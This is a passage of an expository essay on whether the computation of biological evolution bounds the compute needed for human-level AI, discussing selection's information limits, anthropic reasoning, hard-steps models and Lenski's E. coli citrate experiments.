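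Bacterial genes average about 1,000 letters. Even if a gene of that length worked with any half of its letters right, a generous assumption, only about one random sequence in 10^64 would work. Bacteria have had at most about 10^14 generations. If 5 × 10^30 bacteria had been alive throughout and each had tried a new random sequence every generation, they would have made 5 × 10^44 attempts, which is 19 orders of magnitude too few. Chatterjee and colleagues prove more generally that if one search takes exponential time, running a large but feasible number of independent searches in parallel does not make it practical. Recombination, the mixing of genes from two parents, shortens the search by at most a factor proportional to the length of the gene.

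Long genes exist, so at least one of these assumptions must fail in nature. A protein that does its job badly may still help the organism a little, so selection can improve it. Some functions may also be very common among random sequences. Chatterjee and colleagues mention an RNA enzyme that biologists isolated from a pool of random sequences, though they doubt that this could explain long genes in general. Their theorem therefore doesn't establish whether the path to brains had gaps of this kind, but it implies that if there were wide gaps, ordinary amounts of trial and error would not have crossed them, and Earth would have needed luck.

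### How much information selection supplies

Even on a smooth path, each trial reveals little. The program that found the 100-bit string needed about 1,070 trials to gain 100 bits of information, which is less than a tenth of a bit per trial. Biologists have long tried to work out the corresponding rate for natural selection.

In 1957 J.B.S. Haldane, one of the founders of mathematical genetics, used the deaths that natural selection requires to estimate how fast a species can evolve. For a better version of a gene to take over, animals with the old version have to die early or leave fewer young, and a species can sustain only so many such losses in each generation. Haldane found that the total loss depends mainly on how rare the new version was at the start, and hardly at all on how useful it is. He estimated that a species could replace about one gene every 300 generations. A review essay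 in Inference quotes his view that this cost of selection is one of the factors, "perhaps the main one", that set the speed of evolution.

In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), Motoo Kimura measured genetic information by how improbable a genome would be if it had arisen by chance. A result with one chance in two carries one bit, and a result with one chance in four carries two. If each couple has four children and two survive to breed, selection has picked half of the candidates, which seems to limit it to adding one bit per generation.

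The argument is wrong for animals that reproduce sexually. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, a blog post, used limits of this sort to conclude that the DNA that specifies a human must fit into 25 megabytes. An addendum reports a simulation in which each couple had four children and the fitter half survived, as the argument assumes, yet the genome could carry far more information than the argument allows.

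The physicist David MacKay had explained why in a 2003 textbook, *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*. In his model, a genome has 10^8 bits, each correct bit adds equally to fitness, and the members of a varied population have about half their bits right. The number of correct bits varies by chance between members, with a typical spread of about 5,000. If only the better half breed, the parents have about 4,000 more correct bits than the average. Recombination then reshuffles the parents' genes, so the children keep the higher average and regain most of the spread, which selection can act on again. The gain per generation is of the order of the square root of the genome's size. Without recombination, a child differs from its single parent by a few mutations, most of them harmful, and the gain is about one bit. *Sexual and Asexual Paradigms in Evolution*, by Andrews and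 Salzberg, extended MacKay's models to genetic algorithms to help compare them with simple hill climbing.

MacKay's result holds for a model in which the effects of genes simply add up. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a limit that covers many more cases:

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

Here N is the number of individuals, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual. C measures, in bits, how unequal the individuals' chances of reproducing are. If half of them have no offspring and the other half have twice the average, C is 1 and the limit for an asexual population is N bits per generation. Kimura's reasoning gave a limit of about one bit per generation for the same losses.

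Hledík and colleagues show that strong selection on a single gene can yield as little as one bit per unit of C, because most of the selection goes into making the better version spread quickly, while the information gained depends only on whether it eventually spreads. Weak selection on many genes at once can come close to the limit. In one of their simulations, a population of 40 individuals had 1,000 genes, each with a better version that gave a 1% advantage. Selection barely shifted any single gene, but together the genes held 88 bits of information, at a cost C of 0.0012 per generation.

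In a genetic algorithm, N is the number of times the evaluator runs in each generation, so the limit is a few bits per trial, regardless of the number of trials. Breeding only from the best thousandth of candidates would raise C to about 10 bits, but selection that strong uses up the population's variety and slows later progress.

These limits probably did not constrain evolution. The human genome has about 3 × 10^9 letters and can hold at most 6 × 10^9 bits, and Hledík and colleagues think it holds far less. If the 10^21 small animals in Cotra's estimate lived for a couple of weeks each, there were about 10^31 births. That gave evolution far more trials than there are bits in the genome, although nearly all of them were on branches that did not lead to humans.

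### Why more trials at once help less and less

Part of the explanation is that evolution ran most of its trials in parallel, and cumulative selection gains little from parallel trials. When the 100-bit string has 50 errors, one mutated copy improves it by about a third of a bit on average, counting a failure as zero. The best of 1,000 copies is just under four bits better. A thousand times as many trials in each round therefore yields roughly eleven times as much progress, because the copies all start from the same parent and can't build on each other's improvements.

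Populations of asexual organisms such as bacteria behave in a similar way. In a small population, useful mutations arrive one at a time, and each spreads through the whole population before the next appears. Doubling the population doubles the supply of mutations and so doubles the speed of adaptation. In a large population, many useful mutations spread at once in different lineages. Without sex they can't combine, so most of them die out when a fitter lineage takes over. In the long run, the only mutations that matter are those that occur in the few individuals that are already the fittest.

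Desai and Fisher, in *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection* (2007), worked out how fast such a population adapts. In their model there are N individuals, each useful mutation raises the growth rate by the same amount s, and each individual has a chance U of such a mutation per generation. For a large population, the average growth rate rises per generation by approximately

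v ≈ s² × [2 ln(Ns) − ln(s/U)] / [ln(s/U)]²

The population size N appears only inside a logarithm. With an advantage s of 0.01 and a mutation rate U of 10^-5, ln(s/U) is 6.9. For ten million individuals, ln(Ns) is 11.5 and the rate of adaptation v is 3.4 × 10^-5. For 10^14 individuals, ln(Ns) is 27.6 and v is 1.0 × 10^-4, so a population ten million times larger adapts about three times as fast. For small populations, Desai and Fisher use the simpler formula v = NUs², which gives the first row of the table.

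| Individuals | Gain in growth rate per generation | Generations per improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 1.0 × 10^-6 | 10,000 |
| 10^7 | 3.4 × 10^-5 | 300 |
| 10^14 | 1.0 × 10^-4 | 100 |

The large-population formula applies when the fittest individuals are at least about two mutations ahead of the average. Here they are about three ahead in the middle row and eight in the last. The formula also assumes that useful mutations never run out, that their benefits don't depend on one another, that harmful mutations can be ignored and that reproduction is asexual. Biologists still use it, as in *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms*, a 2026 model of how selection divides its effects among the parts of an organism. Sex weakens the interference between mutations but does not remove it. According to *Limits to the rate of adaptive substitution in sexual populations* (2012),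 each mutation that spreads through a sexual population still lowers the chance that others will.

This supports Cotra's suspicion that an efficient search could manage with far smaller populations than nature's. In the example above, shrinking the population from 10^14 to 10^7 would cut the trials per generation by seven orders of magnitude but require three times as many generations, so total trials would fall by about 6.5 orders of magnitude. This is only a rough estimate, because animals mostly reproduce sexually. The reduction also depends on each mutation being useful on its own. Where progress requires two mutations that are useless separately, a large population is much more valuable, because it is more likely to contain the rare individual with both.

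Replacing researchers with a very large number of simultaneous experiments runs into the same difficulty. If each advance builds on the last, the extra experiments mostly duplicate the current step or follow lines that will soon be abandoned. People can at least read and combine one another's results, which bacteria in separate lineages cannot do.

### One score against a million slopes

AI developers train neural networks using gradients rather than blind search. A network's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine what it does, and a gradient gives the direction and rate at which the score would change if each parameter changed slightly. The equivalent in the 100-bit puzzle would be an evaluator that marked every bit right or wrong, so the program could correct all the errors after a single trial.

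Calculating the gradient for every parameter takes only a few times as much computation as calculating the score, whether there are a hundred parameters or a billion. A search that has only scores must estimate the gradient by trying changes. Changing one parameter at a time takes one trial per parameter. Changing them all at random is no better on average, because a random direction among many parameters hardly lines up with the best one.

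Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny proved in *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions* (2017) that methods using only scores usually need at most n times as many steps as ordinary gradient methods, where n is the number of parameters. Their proof applies to convex problems, in which going downhill always leads to the bottom. Neural networks don't satisfy that condition. The number of extra steps can also be much smaller than this limit if the score depends on only a few combinations of parameters. This is one reason why evolution strategies, a family of methods that use only scores, can train large networks.

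For a network with a billion parameters, the ceiling is nine orders of magnitude. This gives some support to Hobbhahn's decision to give the evolution anchor less weight. But gradients need a score that changes smoothly with the parameters. Nobody can calculate a gradient for a choice such as whether to try a different training method, so AI research still has to proceed largely by trials. Besides each trial's final score, researchers look at which examples the model got wrong and how its errors changed during training, and they form ideas about the cause.

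On some problems, this kind of looking makes an enormous difference. One example is a lamp wired to an unknown subset of 100 switches, which lights when an odd number of those switches are on. Someone who records the switches and the lamp a hundred or so times can usually work out the subset with school algebra. But if they can only propose a subset and learn how often it predicts the lamp, they can't tell whether a wrong guess is close, because every wrong subset is right half the time, even one that differs by a single switch. They are left with 2^100 subsets to try. Ordinary gradient training also does badly on large versions of this puzzle.

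The computer scientist Leslie Valiant used such cases in 2009 to define what evolution can achieve. He treated it as a kind of learning that has to succeed in a feasible number of generations with a feasible population, and in which the learner receives only its overall performance and never sees individual examples. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013) explains that this makes evolution a restricted form of learning that theorists already understood. Evolution can't solve the lamp puzzle within these limits, so blind search can fail on problems that take only a little thought. Valiant's theory doesn't show whether any step towards intelligence is such a problem.

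In the same 2013 paper, Artem Kaznatcheev studied landscapes that are hard for a different reason. In his examples, each gene's contribution to fitness depends on its own state and the states of two other genes. On the usual assumptions of complexity theory, every evolutionary process will fail, on some landscapes of this type, to reach a local peak (a genome that no single mutation can improve) in a feasible time. The population may keep improving, but the path to the peak is far too long. *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2019) describes a project to build a simulator for such landscapes and test a later version of Kaznatcheev's claim. It gives Richard Lenski's long-running experiment on bacteria as an example of adaptation that might never end.

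Unlike the lamp puzzle, this result gives thinking no advantage over blind search, because the same assumptions imply that no algorithm could always find the peaks quickly, so human researchers couldn't either. The result also concerns the worst landscapes in a large class, and natural ones may be easier. Evolving intelligence only required climbing a long way, which a population can do without ever reaching a peak.

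### How blind was evolution?

Mutations arise without regard to what will be useful, but earlier selection partly guides their effects. A mutation's effect on an animal depends on the animal's existing genes and on how its body develops, both of which selection has shaped.

Chatterjee and colleagues propose a way round their own negative result, which they call a regeneration process. Gene duplication is a simple case. A working gene is accidentally copied, and the copy can change while the original keeps doing its job. Suppose the copy has 1,000 letters and is two letters away from doing something new. The chance that its first two changes are exactly the right ones is about 1 in 4.5 million. Most copies drift away without gaining the new function, but duplication keeps supplying new ones from the same starting point, and the number of attempts needed no longer grows exponentially with the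 length of the gene. This requires both a starting point close to the target and a repeated supply of copies, since starting close once is not enough.

Evolvability is biologists' term for how readily random variations produce useful changes. Vertebrate limbs are highly evolvable because when a mutation lengthens a leg bone, the muscles, nerves and blood vessels grow to fit, and the other leg usually changes too. If every part needed its own mutation, random variation would hardly ever produce a working longer leg.

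In *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016), the computer scientist Richard Watson and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry argued that evolvability develops much as a neural network learns. If two traits are repeatedly useful together, selection favours links between genes that make the traits vary together, just as a well-known rule for brains strengthens connections between neurons that are often active together. Later mutations then tend to produce combinations that resemble past successes, including some that have never occurred before. This needs no foresight, but it helps only if new problems resemble old ones. The argument relies on close mathematical parallels between learning and evolution, which don't show how much search evolvability saved in the history of life. If it saved a lot, a computer rerun of evolution would have to build up evolvability too, or programmers would have to supply it.

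Animals also learn during their lives, and this can guide evolution even though they don't pass on what they learn. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan built a small model of this in 1987. Each simulated animal had 20 switches in its brain, and only one combination of all 20 gave any benefit, so the fitness landscape was flat apart from a single spike. Genes fixed about half of the switches as on or off and left the others open to learning. Each animal could then try up to 1,000 random settings of its open switches, and the sooner it found the right combination, the more offspring it had.

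About three in a thousand of the first animals had no switch fixed wrongly, so they could find the answer by chance. Those with more switches fixed correctly found it sooner. Learning had turned the spike in fitness into a slope that selection could climb, and correct genes soon spread through the population of 1,000.

A thousand animals with up to 1,000 tries each still make up to a million tries per generation, about as many as the 2^20 possible settings of 20 switches. Testing every setting would therefore have taken about as many tries as one generation. Learning reduced the number of births needed, which matters in nature because a new animal takes far more resources than another try with the same brain. A count of computation, such as Cotra's, must also include the tries inside the brain.

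The size of the genome is a further clue to what evolution had to find. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador pointed out in 2019 that the genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. If 10^11 neurons have 1,000 connections each, and it takes about 37 bits to identify the neuron at the far end of a connection, the full list would need almost 4 × 10^15 bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador concluded that the genome must contain compact rules for growing a brain, which leave experience to fill in the details but give an animal many of its abilities at or soon after birth.

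So evolution searched a space of rules, which is much smaller than the space of all possible wirings, and it used cells that could already follow such rules. This makes the result look more like something people could discover by thinking. But a short description can be extremely hard to find, as the 100-bit string is when partial solutions score nothing.

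## What a single success on Earth can show

Evolution found such rules at least once. We can't tell from that alone whether they were easy to find or Earth was extraordinarily lucky, because people could only ask the question on a planet where the search had succeeded. This kind of bias is called an observation selection effect.

In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, people would probably be living on a planet without it, so its presence on Earth suggests that it isn't. The same inference fails for intelligence, because a planet where it never evolved would have no one to observe its absence. This is why Shulman and Bostrom's easy scenario is so difficult to tell from their hard one, in which only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces intelligence.

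If only one in a million planets with life produced human-level intelligence, rerunning evolution until it succeeded would take about a million attempts on average. Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP covers only the successful planet, so it would understate the computation needed, which would average about 10^47 FLOP.

### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about what people may infer from the fact that they exist. Shulman and Bostrom introduce the two main rules for this inference with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. Someone explains the set-up to you, and then you learn that your room is among the first ten. Which way did the coin land?

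Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers in some reference class, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. Before you learn your room number, you have no reason to favour heads or tails. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% are after tails, so learning that you are in one of those rooms makes heads a hundred times as likely as tails, a probability of 100/101.

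The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) is the extra principle that your existence is a reason to favour hypotheses with more observers. Before you learn your room number, SIA makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads, because tails creates a hundred times as many people whom you might be. Learning the room number then favours heads by the same factor, which leaves the two results equally likely. Shulman compares SIA's reasoning to a radio show that tosses a coin, then phones one random number for heads or a hundred for tails. If your phone rings, tails is more likely.

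SSA implies that our existence doesn't favor either scenario if the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, because all such beings come from planets where intelligence evolved, however rare those planets are. The hard scenario does need a universe vastly larger than the part we can see, or there would probably be no observers at all. SSA does allow inferences from things that observers didn't need in order to exist. For example, if you thought sonar was equally likely to evolve on 1% or on 100% of inhabited planets, finding it on Earth would make the 100% hypothesis a hundred times as likely as the 1% hypothesis.

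SIA, by contrast, strongly favours the easy scenario. That scenario has 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us, so if the two scenarios were equally likely beforehand, SIA makes the easy one 10^1000 times as likely as the hard one. Other evidence could favour the hard scenario by a trillion trillion to one, and the easy scenario would still be 10^976 times as likely.

Even under SIA, the easiest possible evolution of intelligence isn't the most likely. Humans appeared 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and if intelligence usually evolved quickly, latecomers like us would be rarer. An older civilisation might also have settled the Earth before we could evolve, unless something generally stops civilisations from spreading. Advanced civilisations may also run computer simulations of enormous numbers of people with experiences like ours. If so, the number of such people depends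 mostly on how much of the universe civilisations use, and a few civilisations per galaxy might use nearly all of it. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA is compatible with intelligence evolving some orders of magnitude less often than once per solar system, but not so rarely that most of the universe's resources go unclaimed.

Many people find this too strong a conclusion to draw from almost no observation. SIA also has the awkward result that anyone who gives any nonzero probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. Its defenders accept this, and for them the argument from evolution holds up well. Shulman and Bostrom think the picture under SSA is mixed, and that SSA may give the argument moderate support, depending on details of the history of life.

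### Intelligence that evolved more than once

Our existence required evolution to produce human ancestors, but not the clever octopuses that impressed Moravec. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny worm-like animal with an extremely primitive nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. Its descendants also include the nematodes that Cotra used as her average animal. From that ancestor, octopuses evolved good memories, tool use and more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles have. Without any training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and can recognise themselves in a mirror.

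If getting from a worm's nervous system to a crow's brain took extraordinary luck, we would not expect it to have happened on several branches of one planet's family tree. Under SSA, the fact that it did is evidence that such luck wasn't needed, and the development from worm to crow includes much of what interests AI developers.

These animals all inherited their neurons from the same ancestor, so comparing them can't show how much luck it took to evolve those neurons. Shulman and Bostrom treat nervous systems as something that evolved only once on Earth. Eyes evolved in many lineages and look very different in flies, octopuses and people, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the ancestor already had. The ancestor's neurons might likewise have had some obscure property that later made large brains possible, and evolving that property might have taken any amount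 of luck. The animals also shared a planet, whose geology and place in the Solar System may have been unusually favourable.

Nobody has found a second species with human-level intelligence. Octopus and crow brains might work in ways that don't extend that far, just as chess programs beat people at chess but can't easily learn anything else. But the first species to develop technology is likely to take over the niche before another species develops it. Humans have outlived every other hominin and may have helped drive some of them extinct, so the absence of a second such species isn't strong evidence that the last stretch of evolution to human-level intelligence was hard.

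Shulman is left with three possibilities. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to reach from a worm, it may take a lucky step to reach it from something like a crow, or the luck may have come earlier, in the ancestor's neurons. The last would be the least trouble for AI developers, who can study animal brains and copy whatever made them extensible. But working out what to copy is research, so copying doesn't support the claim that compute alone is enough.

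### Hard steps

The timing of evolution gives some information about the periods that the evidence from clever animals doesn't cover. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the time intelligence took to evolve on Earth was within a factor of about two of the Sun's total lifetime. He could see no reason for the two to match, since one depends on biology and the other on how stars burn. If intelligence typically evolved much faster, we should find ourselves on a much younger planet. If it typically takes far longer, most planets lose their star before intelligence evolves, and the few where it does evolve must still fit the process within their star's lifetime. Carter concluded that it typically takes far longer and that intelligent life is rare.

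He proposed that evolution had to pass a few hard steps, each of which would take longer on average than the whole time available. The economist Robin Hanson illustrated this with locks. Many people each have one hour to open five locks in a row by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Nearly everyone fails, and you hear only about the successes. In Hanson's example of a success, the two easy locks take about 18 seconds and five minutes, and the other three take between 15 and 19 minutes each. You can't tell from those times which of the three was hardest, and even a lock with an average time of a million years would take about as long in a successful run.

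This happens because a hard step is about equally likely to occur at any moment in a period much shorter than its average time. If *n* hard steps all happen within a habitable period *T*, their dates are therefore spread out like *n* points thrown at random onto a line. On average, step number *m* comes at

*m* × *T* / (*n* + 1)

and the time left over after the last step is *T* / (*n* + 1). The chance of completing all the steps by time *t* grows in proportion to *t^n*. According to *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), researchers have used the same model since 1953 to describe how cancers appear after several rare mutations, and they have confirmed the power law there.

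Carter assumed that the Earth would stay habitable for 10 billion years, which fits one or two hard steps. Later climate models cut the total to 5 or 6 billion, because the Sun is getting brighter and will make the Earth too hot for complex life in roughly a billion years. A shorter remaining period suggests more steps, and Carter raised his count in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). Hanson calculated that if there were seven hard steps, only 21% of the planets that produce intelligence would do so as early as the Earth did.

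So the steps were probably few and far apart. Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. This counts against the idea that the human brain needed hundreds of separate improbable steps, but it doesn't limit how improbable any one step was. A single step with odds of one in 10^1000 would raise an estimate of the computation needed as much as a hundred steps with odds of one in 10^10 each.

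The model can also miss another kind of bad luck. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but usually with a design that can't grow into a large brain, and whichever design comes first keeps out the rest. Intelligence would then be rare, but the dates would look normal on the planets that had it.

### How hard were the steps?

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) tried to estimate the difficulty of the steps as well as their number. They chose four transitions: the origin of life, the first complex cells (eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants), sexual reproduction and human intelligence. For each, they gave equal prior probability to every order of magnitude of average waiting time, from roughly the time a bacterium takes to divide up to 10^10 billion years. They then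 updated on the dates in the fossil record and corrected for the fact that observers exist only on planets where all four transitions happened.

The prior assigned 18% probability to waiting times that would give a planet like Earth more than a 1% chance of completing the sequence. The posterior assigned them 0.03%. It assigned about 89% to waiting times that would make the chance less than one in 10^24, and the observable universe has only about 10^24 stars.

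Those last odds come largely from the starting assumptions. If a transition took a billion years on Earth, the fossil record is strong evidence against an average of 100 million years. But once the average is long enough, making it longer hardly changes what successful planets look like, so we can't use fossils to distinguish a very slow step from a far slower one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this and calculated which assumptions would reverse their result. If they assumed that no transition could take longer than about 4 billion years on average, there would be a 50% chance that planets like Earth succeed more than one time in ten.

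They consider such a limit unrealistic, because a step that needs an exact combination of rare events could take almost any length of time. The 100-bit string with no score for partial solutions is an example of such a step, but nobody knows whether any real transition was like that. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) is more cautious about a similar inference and calls our late arrival "weak evidence" that life rarely develops into intelligence. Under SIA, the conclusion reverses. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues weighted each set of waiting times by its chance of producing intelligent life, the extremely slow ones dropped out.

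### Rare, or only delayed?

Carter wrote that it was hard to think of a reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed. In *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) give several, and argue that we arrived late because the Earth took a long time to become habitable for us. The main reason is oxygen. Judging from the highest settlements, people need at least 53% to 59% of the present level to live somewhere permanently, and the air did not reliably contain that much until about 400 million years ago, when 91% of the Earth's history had passed. Complex cells and animals need less, but probably could not have evolved in the first half of that history either.

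Mills and colleagues also question whether events that seem to have happened only once really did, and whether any that did were improbable. Evidence disappears over time. Plants owe their photosynthesis to an ancestral cell that took in a bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long regarded this event as unique, until they found that the ancestors of an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had done much the same thing with a different bacterium only 90 to 140 million years ago. *Paulinella* has just three known photosynthetic species, and if such a group had arisen a billion years ago and died out, nobody would know. A successful innovation can also prevent repeats by occupying the niche or by destroying the conditions in which it arose, and life itself may have done both.

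They don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and they acknowledge in its favour that the five most popular candidates for hard steps are about 0.84 billion years apart on average, with the longest gap only two or three times the shortest. Still, according to *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), the criticism has reduced the impact of the "grabby aliens" model by Hanson and colleagues, which relies on a similar picture of evolution.

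In 2021, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried a version of their model in which intelligence could not evolve until there was enough oxygen and vertebrates had reached land. This version still assigned more than 60% of the probability to chances below one in 10^12. They also argue that any rival model has to explain why complex cells and other transitions, as well as intelligence, took roughly as long to appear as the Earth stays habitable.

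Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts the delays and keeps the hard steps. He adds to the model a total delay *D*, during which the next step can't happen, so that the last of *n* steps comes on average at

(*nT* + *D*) / (*n* + 1)

If there is no delay, the habitable period lasts 5.7 billion years and humans appear 80% of the way through it, the best fit is four steps. A delay of 1.5 billion years lowers the best fit to between two and three. Watson's candidates for the steps are oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, the origin of complex cells, and the emergence of humans. He includes humans because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years.

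That last candidate is the most worrying for AI. Computers don't need photosynthesis, but an AI developer might have to reproduce an unlikely step between clever animals and people. Mills and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that this step was unlikely. One is that humans may have taken it first and then kept other species from doing the same. Watson points out that astronomers can test part of the dispute. If there are no hard steps, most planets where life begins and has enough time should end up with oxygen-rich air. If his version is right, astronomers will almost certainly find no such planets. Neither result would provide much evidence about the step from apes to people.

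### How large a correction forecasts need

If rerunning evolution on one planet takes 10^41 FLOP, as Cotra estimates, then rerunning it until a planet succeeds would take an average of 10^41 FLOP divided by each planet's chance of success.

| Chance of success per planet | FLOP needed on average |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10^42 |
| 1 in 10^12, roughly one success per galaxy | 10^53 |
| 1 in 10^24, roughly one per observable universe | 10^65 |
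| 1 in 10^1000 | 10^1041 |

These corrections are too large if the luck came early. Cotra's count starts with nervous systems, and nobody building AI has to evolve cells first. Luck in the origin of life or of complex cells therefore doesn't add to the computation required, and the odds that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated for their whole sequence shouldn't go into the table unadjusted. The corrections should cover only luck since the first neurons, plus luck in the origin of neurons themselves if programmers would have to rediscover their design.

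A simulation could also save its progress, which natural evolution can't. Suppose three hard steps remain and each has one chance in 100 of happening in the time allowed. Only one planet in a million would get through all three. A programmer who saved the population after each success and restarted from there would need about 300 attempts, each covering a single step. But this works only if the program can detect each step when it happens. If the step was a slightly different neuron whose advantages appeared half a billion years later, an ordinary performance test wouldn't detect it, and somebody would have to know what to look for.

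SIA is the most favorable of these positions to the claim that compute alone can produce intelligence. If we exclude simulated observers, SIA implies that intelligence should be fairly common among planets with life, and the correction should be small. If we include them, SIA is roughly compatible with one success per galaxy, so even under SIA the total could be anywhere from about 10^41 to 10^53 FLOP.

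Under SSA, the answer depends on whether anything very unlikely has happened since the first neurons. If Mills and colleagues are right that nothing has, the estimate of 10^41 stands. The long wait for oxygen barely affects it, because the 400 million years since it ended are about 10^16 seconds, the period Cotra used. If Watson is right about humans, or the ancestral neurons were a fluke, the clever animals and the fossil dates set no upper limit on the compute needed. Enough compute would still work in principle, but nobody could estimate how much that is.

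The effect on a forecast such as Cotra's is modest. Cotra gave the evolution anchor 10% of her total weight. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-five chance of a hard step that AI developers would have to repeat should move a fifth of that weight, or two percentage points, to some higher, unknown amount of computation.

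## Laboratory evolution and screening

Biologists can rerun small pieces of evolution in the laboratory, though nobody can rerun the history of life to see how often it produces intelligence. In these experiments, biologists can count the trials, restart a population from an earlier date, and change the evaluator to see whether the search speeds up.

### Twelve flasks

In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) describes the routine. Every day somebody moves 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where the cells multiply a hundredfold, to about 500 million, before they run out of glucose. Nobody chooses the mutations or which cells to keep. The laboratory freezes a sample every 500 generations, which take about 75 days at 6.64 doublings a day,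 and can revive it later.

The populations changed in similar ways. All twelve came to grow faster than their ancestor, with large gains at first and smaller ones later. Their cells became larger, and at least three genes mutated in every population.

The flasks also contain citrate, which helps the cells obtain iron. Many bacteria can eat citrate, but *E. coli* normally can't take it up when oxygen is present. In 2003, after about 31,000 generations, some cells in one flask began to use it. This gave them a large advantage, because the flasks contain far more citrate than glucose. The flask eventually became visibly cloudier with cells (Michigan State University, *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU*, 2025).

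At 500 million cell divisions a day, each population had gone through about 2.3 trillion divisions by the time the trait appeared, so the twelve together took up to 28 trillion to produce it once. The true number is probably somewhat lower, because the evolved cells were larger and less numerous. National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* puts the odds at one in ten trillion per bacterium per generation. It adds that each population had probably already undergone every typical genetic change several times.

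### Restarting from the freezer

The ability to use citrate might have needed one extremely rare mutation, in which case cells from any date should be equally likely to evolve the ability. Or it might have depended on earlier mutations that did nothing for citrate use by themselves, in which case later cells should be more likely to evolve it.

Blount, Borland and Lenski tested this with the frozen samples in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (2008). They revived bacteria from twelve points in the population's history, let them evolve again, and moved them to dishes where citrate was the only food. According to National Geographic's *A New Step In Evolution*, they tested 40 trillion cells and got only a handful of citrate users. None came from the 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor or the 9 trillion cells from clones sampled in the first 15,000 generations.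 Later clones were significantly more likely to produce citrate users.

The failures alone would be weak evidence, since a one-in-28-trillion event would probably not occur in 17 trillion cells anyway. The contrast with the later clones supports the second explanation.

Blount then sequenced the genomes of 29 clones. *E. coli* already has a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but it switches the gene off when oxygen is present. In the successful lineage, a duplication put a copy of that gene next to a DNA switch that stays on in oxygen. The first cells with this arrangement used citrate poorly, but further copies of it improved their use of citrate, and they came to dominate the population after about 33,000 generations. Blount also found that three lineages had coexisted in the flask for more than 10,000 generations before the change, and that all three contained cells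 able to evolve citrate use. He inferred that several earlier mutations had helped make the change possible.

This is a mild version of the problem with the 100-bit string that scores nothing until it is complete. Being closer to using citrate gave a cell no advantage in the flasks. A lineage could only get closer through mutations that spread for other reasons, and only one of the twelve populations ever evolved the ability to use it.

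### The same trait in weeks

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, suspected that *E. coli* took so long to evolve citrate use in Lenski's experiment more because of the conditions in the flasks than because of the mutations. They had a clue from a 1982 experiment in which Hall left *E. coli* for 14 days in a medium containing citrate and an unusual sugar. He wanted cells that could eat the sugar, but got cells that ate the citrate.

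Van Hofwegen and colleagues distinguish a genetic screen, in which both the mutant and its parent can grow, from direct selection, in which only the mutant can. Lenski's flasks were an unintended screen, because every cell could live on glucose. In their simplest experiment, Van Hofwegen and colleagues put about three billion cells of another laboratory strain, unmodified, into a flask with citrate as the only food, and citrate-using mutants appeared within 40 days. In other versions they added a little glucose or glycerol and moved 1% of the cells to a new flask once a week. They obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants in all. The first steps took as few as 12 generations, and later improvements came within 100. They sequenced four of the mutants and found the same kinds of mutation that Blount had found. A strain without the transporter gene never evolved the ability to use citrate.

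Their closest imitation of the original experiment used Lenski's own strain and a medium equivalent to his, but left a week between transfers instead of a day. It produced a citrate user after 63 days, or roughly 60 generations. The extra days probably mattered because they gave weak citrate users time to grow after the glucose ran out. With daily transfers, such cells have only a few hours to grow before the next transfer discards 99% of the culture.

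Van Hofwegen and colleagues showed that the ancestor didn't need 31,000 generations of preparation. But their conclusion that the rarity was "an artifact of the experimental conditions" goes a little too far, because their work doesn't explain why later clones did better than early ones in the 2008 experiments. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, argue that the population had to keep its potential to adapt until competition subsided. This fits the theory of large asexual populations, in which a lineage with a small advantage tends to die out when another gains a bigger one. Early in the experiment, big gains on glucose were still available, so a weak ability to eat citrate would have had little chance of spreading.

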